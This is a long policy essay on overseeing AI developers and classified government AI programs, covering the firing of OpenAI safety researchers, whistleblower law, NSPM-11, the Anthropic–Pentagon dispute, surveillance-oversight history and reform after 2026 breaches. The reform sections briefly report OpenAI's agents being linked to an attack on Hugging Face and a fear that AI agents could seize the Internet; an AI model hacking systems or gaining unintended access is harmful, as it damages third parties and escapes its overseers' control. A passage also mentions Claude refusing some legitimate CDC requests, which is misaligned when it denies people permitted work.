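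The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the events before the dismissals. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyze the Hugging Face logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

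In its first statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI accused the three researchers it had fired of handling sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. In the full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

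Korbak and Balesni describe the reasons differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He told the Journal that he had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

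In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He told the Journal that he had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but only after getting permission to talk to him and removing company secrets.

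Wang's case is different because she says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

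### What remains unproved

OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three gave secrets to an outsider. All three deny it, and Greenblatt also denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show whether the chats contained secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but a company investigating a leak also has reason to worry about conversations it cannot check.

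There is also no proof that OpenAI fired the researchers for their views on safety, though the timing and the lack of written reasons make that suspicion reasonable. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Balesni said that in the week he left he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. But the published report about Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to investigate. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. In November, however, it signed METR as one of its assessors, with a narrow scope.

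Both sides agree that the use of Signal was part of the reason for the firings. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, so the company punished contact with an outsider at least partly because of the channel, whether or not the messages contained secrets.

The effect on other employees is also uncertain. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Balesni has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the worry is plausible because OpenAI had just examined the phones of people who worked with outside investigators.

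On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also described a warning given months before the Hugging Face attack. Two employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warning in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, who leads the group. If this account is right, the employees used an internal channel, but their warning went to the people responsible for the schedule.

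### Which parts of the intelligence route would carry over

Employees of AI developers need someone to whom they can lawfully disclose secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly meets this need. It protects a person who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But an outside evaluator is not a government official and is usually not the employee's lawyer, and a dangerous model design may not violate any law. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators either, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversation with Greenblatt even if Korbak had warned of a catastrophic danger.

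Adding every evaluator to the list would risk leaks. A better rule would name particular evaluators, bind them to secrecy and tell employees in writing what they may share. The Journal reported that Anthropic partly did this by telling employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures. That rule is clear, but it excludes the kind of information that most worried the OpenAI researchers. Employees could report on the excluded subjects to a government recipient with secure facilities.

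The 1998 Act's deadlines are easier to copy. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives had filed a complaint under similar rules, and it had been found credible, it would have reached the overseer within 21 days, well before the attack. SB 53 requires monthly updates from the company but sets no deadline for California's attorney general to respond. A deadline for deciding whether a report is credible would help, as long as the company could not suspend it by disputing a definition, as the administration did with the Ukraine complaint.

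The accused organization should also not be able to delay a report. SB 53 improves on the 1998 Act here, because an employee can report directly to the attorney general without the company's permission. A regulator should be able to tell legislators that a serious complaint exists, as Atkinson did, even while its contents stay secret. That would be less useful if the company could identify the employee by searching phones, so the law should restrict searches for evidence of protected reports.

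SB 53 offers a stronger remedy than intelligence employees have. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. In the OpenAI case, that could force the company to show a court the evidence it has kept private. But the researchers would first have to show they had made a protected report. Their internal arguments about model design might qualify if they warned of a specific catastrophic danger, but a general argument about research policy probably would not.

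### Equity and rival employers

Many employees of AI companies hold shares in their employer, so they may lose money if a disclosure delays a product or lowers the company's value. They usually forfeit unvested shares when they leave, and even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's help. But an employee who has already sold enough shares may be better able to risk losing their job than a government analyst who lives on a salary.

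Double back pay may not make up for lost equity. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, loses $2 million in unvested shares when the company fires her, and wins her case after a year. Double back pay would give her $800,000, but she would have lost $2.4 million in salary and shares. Unless the court also restored the shares or compensated her for them, she would be $1.6 million worse off than if she had kept her job.

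AI employees can also usually move to a rival, which makes dismissal less frightening than losing a clearance. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists former OpenAI safety leaders who moved to rivals, including John Schulman (Anthropic) and Lilian Weng (Thinking Machines). But an employee who can leave easily may leave without filing a complaint, and the developer then loses someone who might have objected to its next decision. If the employee joins a competitor, a later warning can look like an attempt to hurt a rival. Other companies with secrets may also be reluctant to hire someone whose employer says it fired them for a breach of trust.

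The federal bill would protect former employees, who may feel free to speak only after they have found another job. SB 53 does not expressly mention them. Former employees can no longer look up records, so the overseer would need to act on what they remember and obtain the documents itself.

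## Classified government AI programs

When an intelligence agency runs a commercial model on its own classified network, the developer's employees may have nothing to report because they cannot see how the agency uses it. Oversight then needs to focus on the agency. The record of surveillance oversight applies more directly here than to private developers because it involves many of the same agencies, committees and secrecy rules.

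### Deeks's two black boxes

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the use of AI in classified national security programs a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around the programs. The inner box, in Lawfare's summary, is the model, whose reasoning can be opaque even to the people who built it. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that AI worsens an old problem, because national security decisions were already among a government's most consequential and least open to the public. Patel (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare, found that it amply demonstrated this thesis.

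The secrecy of a classified program and the opacity of its AI models are hard to overcome together. Governments usually deal with secrecy by clearing a few judges or legislators, but clearance does little to help a judge who cannot follow a model's reasoning. Researchers deal with opacity by letting many outsiders test a model, which secrecy prevents.

If the NSA used a model to choose Section 702 targets, an analyst's written reason for believing that a target is a foreigner abroad might just repeat the model's conclusion. The Justice Department lawyer auditing the decision then could not tell what evidence supported it, but could still check the results. If 2 percent of the model's choices were Americans, a random sample of 200 would include at least one about 98 percent of the time. Finding one would be enough to suspend the tool without understanding how it works, as long as someone could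 independently establish who the 200 people were.

Deeks suggested in 2023 that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of national security AI much as it regulates covert action. The president must approve each covert operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. In earlier work, she argued that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can partly stand in for a public that does not know what its government is doing.

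The covert action model would make it harder for an agency to introduce a dangerous system without a senior official taking responsibility. But covert operations are relatively few and distinct, whereas analysts may use one model for hundreds of routine tasks, with no obvious moment for the president to approve its use. Notice to Congress also helps only if it is accurate, and the NSA's description of the alert list was inaccurate for years.

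### The 2024 rules and the memorandum that replaced them

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), along with a public framework for how agencies could use AI. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, it required testing, human oversight and other safeguards. Agencies had to keep a yearly inventory of these uses, but the framework did not require them to publish it, so the public could not tell which systems the rules applied to.

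President Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

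| | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A list of specific uses | A general ban on censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A list, with minimum safeguards | No separate category; testing and security measures for all national security AI |
| Inventory | Yearly, for high-impact uses | None in the memorandum |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard for up to a year | Let an agency keep a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the policy, for up to a year |

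The duties to test systems and obey the law still apply, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because it covers only what the law already prohibited. Several of the 2024 bans also repeated existing law, but with a specific list, an auditor at least knows what to look for.

The meaning of a waiver has changed the most. In 2024, a waiver recorded that an agency had set aside a protection, so it was a natural place for an overseer to start. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and a waiver records an exception to that rule. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

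Some of the 2024 structure could return. NSPM-11 ordered a governance policy within 90 days, by September 3, which should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules still include a high-impact category, inventories and waivers. But the memorandum does not require officials to publish the policy, and it also ordered a classified annex. It mentions publication only for baseline security practices and, "where appropriate", for testing methods.

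EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The accusation fits the published text, which states the right principles but gives outsiders almost no way to check whether agencies follow them. The classified annex may be more specific, but if so, some of the rules themselves are secret.

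### Anthropic's two limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over who decides how the government may use a model it has bought. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history.

Intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department had a version called Claude Gov, which had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

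In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

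Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also believed that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

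Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" in private but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the written justification in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that the department would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile company, which might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He later said Anthropic had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

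Thayer (2026), writing from outside the department, defends it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses. The objection is serious if the department would have to call the supplier in the middle of an operation. It is less convincing against a limit both sides agreed on in advance, because the department can plan around it or buy from someone else.

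### Whether a contract can act as oversight

If a contract permits "all lawful uses" of a model, an agency may rely on a secret interpretation of the law to decide which uses are allowed. In 2012, such a contract would have let the NSA use a model to analyze its bulk phone records, because the Second Circuit did not rule the program unlawful until 2015. A contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans would have given the supplier a separate standard to apply.

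The supplier also needs to know what its customer is doing, and Anthropic did not. The court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, or change or shut down a model after delivery. It also could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them. If the department had broken the surveillance limit, Anthropic might never have found out.

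One possible exception is that, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. In any case, questioning a vendor is not a systematic way to monitor how Claude is used.

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which doesn't require seeing the customer's prompts. But refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners later arranged a fix.

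Contract limits are therefore weak oversight, though Anthropic's refusal did make some information public. The public learned that the department would not accept an exception for mass surveillance, and the lawsuit produced records that the department had not shown Anthropic. The law also required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of the designation. His letters did not describe which less drastic measures he had considered, and the court found nothing on the subject elsewhere in the record.

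The government has since made this kind of refusal harder. A January memorandum from Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" term in every Defense Department AI contract, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can block the use of a system that a mission depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client advisory *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn NSPM-11's principles into contract requirements. A company that wants limits on use may also lose business to a rival that doesn't ask for them.

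A better arrangement would keep the limit in the contract but have an inspector general check compliance. The inspector general could sample the recorded prompts and risk scores, if the department keeps them, and tell Congress whether anyone had violated the limit. The supplier would learn only whether the department had complied. It would have no veto during an operation, which would address the department's main complaint.

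### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the government in court in both California and Washington because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

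The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The second statute is broader, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, even if Anthropic meant well. The judges wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

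The statutes explain much of the difference between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit thought it had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's advocacy. Hegseth's and Trump's posts on February 27 support both readings, because they attacked the company's terms and its politics in the same few paragraphs.

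The D.C. Circuit's reading matters more for oversight because a supplier may now count as a supply chain risk if it trains a limit into its model, yet it cannot detect violations if it puts the limit only in its contract. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could designate as a risk any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review adds that the same logic could apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

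Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the broader law remains in force, so the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

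### Who could check a classified AI program

Four kinds of overseers already have some authority over these programs:

- Congress can demand classified briefings and cut off money, mainly through its intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees.
- Inspectors general can read internal records and question staff, but the president can fire them, as Trump fired Michael Atkinson after the Ukraine complaint.
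- The FISA court approves the rules for handling data collected under FISA. It could ask about a model that reads those data, but it has no say over autonomous weapons or over data that an agency buys from a broker.
- PCLOB can examine how counterterrorism programs affect privacy and civil liberties.

A model could recreate the search filter problem for the FISA court. If an analyst asked a model to summarize what a foreign target's contacts have been discussing, the summary might describe an American's messages even though the analyst never typed that person's name. Press accounts of the March 2026 ruling suggest the court might well treat this as a search for the American, but only if it knew the tool existed.

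The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could tell the public what it found more easily than any other oversight body, but it has lost most of its members. Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, recounts that Trump fired its three Democratic members on January 27, 2025, without giving a cause. That left one Republican, Beth Williams. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports as a board.

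After a district court ordered the members' reinstatement, the D.C. Circuit put the government's appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That case, over Trump's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concerns whether Congress can stop a president from removing such officials without cause. If Congress cannot, the PCLOB members have little left to argue. Even if it can, they have a harder case than the FTC commissioner, because the law that created PCLOB does not expressly require a president to have cause to fire its members.

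Senator Ron Wyden said that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) discussed a secret interpretation of Section 702 in a classified annex in 2023 but left the subject out of its 2026 report. The board's weakening may explain the omission, though a full board might have left it out too. Restoring the board would only partly help with overseeing AI, because its reviews are limited to counterterrorism.

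### Technical staff, inventories and separate testers

An article in Just Security, a national security law site, proposes that the congressional committees organize their staff by subject instead of by agency, so that the same people could follow AI across all the intelligence agencies. It also recommends that Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers independent scientific advice until 1995, and hold closed briefings twice a year on the most important AI projects.

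Senator Rockefeller could not discuss the warrantless surveillance program with his staff, so hiring engineers would not have been enough. A law would also have to guarantee that some technical staff could attend the briefings.

The same article is less convincing when it calls for more trust. It recommends informal conversations between agencies and committees, on the condition that Congress never use them to reprimand the agencies. Officials might speak more frankly about a failing project under that rule. But if they disclosed that a model had searched Americans' messages without approval, the committees would need to be able to act.

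The most practical proposal is to share classified inventories of AI uses with Congress, which otherwise may not know what to ask for. The 2024 framework already required agencies to list their high-impact uses. The inventory should record what each model does, which data it can read, who supplied it, and which limits or waivers apply. Congress could require a new entry whenever an agency connects a model to a new collection of Americans' data, instead of waiting for the next yearly list.

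An inventory is still self-reporting, but an inspector general could check it against contracts, computing bills and the list of accounts that can open each database. The inspector general could then easily ask about any model that appears in the bills but not in the inventory. These checks would miss a small tool that an analyst built on an approved system, so the inspector general should also visit offices. The Justice Department found the FBI's participants filter that way.

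Testing by a separate agency would address the inner box. NSPM-11 instead has the Defense Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence write the standard test methods for national security AI. They know the work best, but they also want to use the systems. The Energy Department's laboratories have scientists with security clearances and could run some of the tests, although NSPM-11 includes that department in the same push for adoption. CAISI has relevant experience, but the White House has shown that it can stop the center from publishing.

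Tests should cover the whole system as analysts use it, no matter who runs them. According to the California court, the Defense Department and cloud providers run security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before it is approved for use. Such tests can reveal that a model makes mistakes or refuses orders, but if an analyst later asks a reliable model to compile files on protesters, an overseer could find that out only from records of the model's use.

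## Reform after scandal

Congress created many of the surveillance checks described so far only after journalists exposed a secret program. It set up the FISA court after 1974 reports of domestic spying, and it added the amici and the duty to publish major court opinions after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. If AI oversight develops the same way, the breaches of summer 2026 should produce new rules, but they may come late and cover little beyond what went wrong.

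### Two theories of why legislators act late

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they look for problems themselves, for example by holding routine hearings or inspecting samples of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens, companies and interest groups ways to complain, and step in when someone does. The paper argues that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because patrols take time and often find nothing wrong. A Congress that rarely inspects an agency may therefore still be overseeing it.

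Congress can rely on people to report an agency's harm to them only if they know about it. Americans under secret surveillance usually don't, so the warning has tended to come from a leak to a journalist. Congress did not plan for oversight to depend on leaks, and prosecutors may charge the leaker.

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, argues that lawmakers pay little attention to intelligence until a shock, such as a scandal or a missed attack. They then investigate intensely, pass reforms and lose interest again. Johnson (2018) counts the inquiry into the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s among the most prominent of these investigations. After the Snowden leaks, he called Congress "a reactive institution", according to the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*.

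The theories differ on whether legislators mainly lack information or attention. If they lack information, we would expect them to act once a committee learns of an abuse, but if they lack attention, a committee may know about a program for years and do little until the public finds out.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 Act

On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on antwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. Five weeks later the Senate set up the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church. Over the next 15 months it questioned officials and read the agencies' internal files. It found that the NSA had received copies of millions of international telegrams from cable companies, that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. Congress created permanent intelligence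 committees in 1976 and 1977 and passed FISA in October 1978, 46 months after Hersh's story.

FISA required a court order for most foreign intelligence wiretapping inside the country. It also gave that wiretapping a firmer legal basis. Presidents had claimed the power to do it without a warrant. Under FISA, the government could get an order in secret, usually without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary wiretap requires. The law did not cover most collection abroad.

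The committee had also wanted a charter setting legal limits for all the intelligence agencies. Congress gave up on that in 1980, after the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan changed the political mood. FISA's limits lasted longer, and the September 11 attacks did more to weaken them than fading interest did. In October 2001, 45 days after the attacks, Congress significantly loosened the limits by letting the government use FISA when foreign intelligence was only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance.

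*An Era of Inquiry*, an academic study of the 1975 investigations, describes them as the culmination of pressures that had built up over the preceding decades, and cautions against giving the scandal too much credit. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but left open whether it needed one for foreign agents. Congress therefore already had a reason to legislate, and Hersh's story may have affected the timing of the legislation more than its content.

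### Warrantless wiretapping and the 2008 law

The Times revealed President Bush's warrantless surveillance program on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year. Some congressional leaders had known about it since 2001, and Senator Rockefeller had written his letter of concern in 2003. This history fits Johnson's theory better than the explanation that Congress simply lacked information, although the secrecy rules also kept those leaders from getting advice or rallying their colleagues.

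Congress passed the law that created Section 702 in July 2008, nearly 31 months after the Times story. The law required the government to get an individual court order to target an American abroad, where the attorney general's approval had been enough before. But it also authorized much of what the Times had exposed, and it gave phone companies immunity for having helped, which ended about 40 lawsuits.

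Legalization subjected the collection to yearly court review and to the audits that later caught the FBI's improper searches. But some early limits did not last. In 2011 the FISA court let the NSA search part of the Section 702 data for Americans, which the agency's earlier rules had prohibited. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

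President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015, nearly two years after the first Snowden story appeared on June 5, 2013. The Act ended bulk collection under Section 215. Instead, the NSA could ask phone companies for the records of a suspicious number, the numbers in contact with it, and the numbers in contact with those.

Even under this narrower program, the NSA received more than 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders concerning 40 targets. A year later it announced that it was deleting every record it had collected under the program since 2015, because phone companies had sent data it had no authority to receive. It then shut the program down. In this case the restriction on the NSA became stronger as public attention faded, partly because the replacement program worked so badly.

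Other parts of the reform have weakened. Congress later limited the issues amici may address in the yearly Section 702 reviews, and in 2026 officials missed the deadline to release the ruling on search filters.

Snowden also exposed collection under Section 702, which Congress barely changed in 2015, so exposure alone does not explain which programs Congress restricts. The phone records program, which Congress did restrict, had little proven value, and a federal appeals court had just ruled it unlawful. Section 702 had stronger evidence of usefulness and no comparable defeat in court.

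### What the pattern predicts

The three episodes suggest that reform will focus on the exposed practice, may legalize a version of it, and will weaken once attention moves on. The last prediction has the least support, because the ban on bulk collection of phone records has held. Three cases are also a small sample, and each ended in a law. Including scandals that Congress ignored might make reform look less likely.

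The delay can also be shorter than 24 to 46 months. With Section 702 about to expire, Congress passed the 2024 reforms 11 months after the public learned of the FBI's improper searches.

### Pauses and inquiries after the 2026 breaches

The alarm over AI agents worked more like the one McCubbins and Schwartz described. Hugging Face discovered that it had been attacked and disclosed this publicly, so no leaker was needed. OpenAI paused some training, then restarted its large run for future versions of Astra on August 28, which was 39 days after it identified its agents' connection to the attack.

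In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

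The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in October by subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relayed an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

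These cases rely on existing law, which could punish a company that misled its customers about safety but may not help if the company described a dangerous practice honestly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

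California moved fastest on new rules. In September, Governor Newsom issued an order to state agencies that led to the November proposals. Around the end of September, the state also adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

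- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other checks.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The companies' leaders and the administration also read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

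The Accord gained some deadlines on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has followed through. But none of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public, so outsiders may learn that a company hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

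### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would make several of these commitments compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became public (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They must have been working on it before then, so the scandal did not prompt the bill, though it may have increased support for it. The bill had five original cosponsors and 11 by mid-November.

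It would require independent audits, incident reports and ongoing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could use that power even on a model no customer had ever used, whereas the duties in California's SB 53 do not let the state stop such a model.

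Congress has not passed it. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Congress did act on AI's energy supply. On December 1 the House gave final approval, by 249 votes to 176, to a bill that speeds up permits for projects on federal land, including data centers (KUNC, *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026)).

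Like the federal whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it. If the incoming Democratic majorities pass a new version, Trump could still veto it.

### Which predictions fit so far

The prediction that reform will focus on the exposed practice is fairly accurate here. The Accord specifically mentions hacking and unintended access, California's agencies want to count losses of control as incidents, and a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. However, the Accord also covers biological and chemical dangers, and the FRONTIER Act reaches well beyond hacking. Less visible problems have received less attention. For example, none of these measures clearly requires a developer to publish a new interpretation of its safety framework.

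It is too early to judge whether Congress will legalize what it set out to stop. The Bush administration wanted its surveillance to continue, but nobody is asking for permission to let AI agents break into other companies. The closer parallel would be a federal law that protects risky development from tougher rules.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how that could happen. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the model, no other agency could suspend it, and the law would override some state rules. Nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches came near the bill's threshold for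 harm. Still, the draft would require testing and outside evaluation, so it does more than protect developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Public attention to AI has not faded yet. In one exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A better test will be whether the companies still pay for demanding audits in 2028 if no major breach has occurred by then.

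### An accident that leaves no time for reform

Waiting for a scandal is tolerable when the damage can be limited afterward. The NSA could delete phone records, and Congress could end the program that collected them. A severe AI accident might be impossible to reverse, or might disable the institutions that would normally respond.

Even in a less extreme case, a law could come too late. If Congress takes as long to respond to the Hugging Face attack as it did after Snowden, it would pass a law in July 2028, or in May 2030 if it takes as long as it did after Hersh's story. In September 2026 Amodei said he feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole Internet in the next six months to a year, according to CNA. His forecast may be far too pessimistic, but if it is right, the danger would arrive by September 2027, before Congress acted on either schedule.

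Congress moves much faster after a disaster, as it did in the 45 days after September 11. Relying on this speed helps only if the first disaster is survivable, and laws written in a hurry can be bad. Acting early is also risky, because legislators may guess wrong about the technology. FISA's 1978 definitions distinguished between wire and radio communications, and by 2007 officials were arguing that changes in the phone network had brought foreign calls under rules meant for domestic ones.

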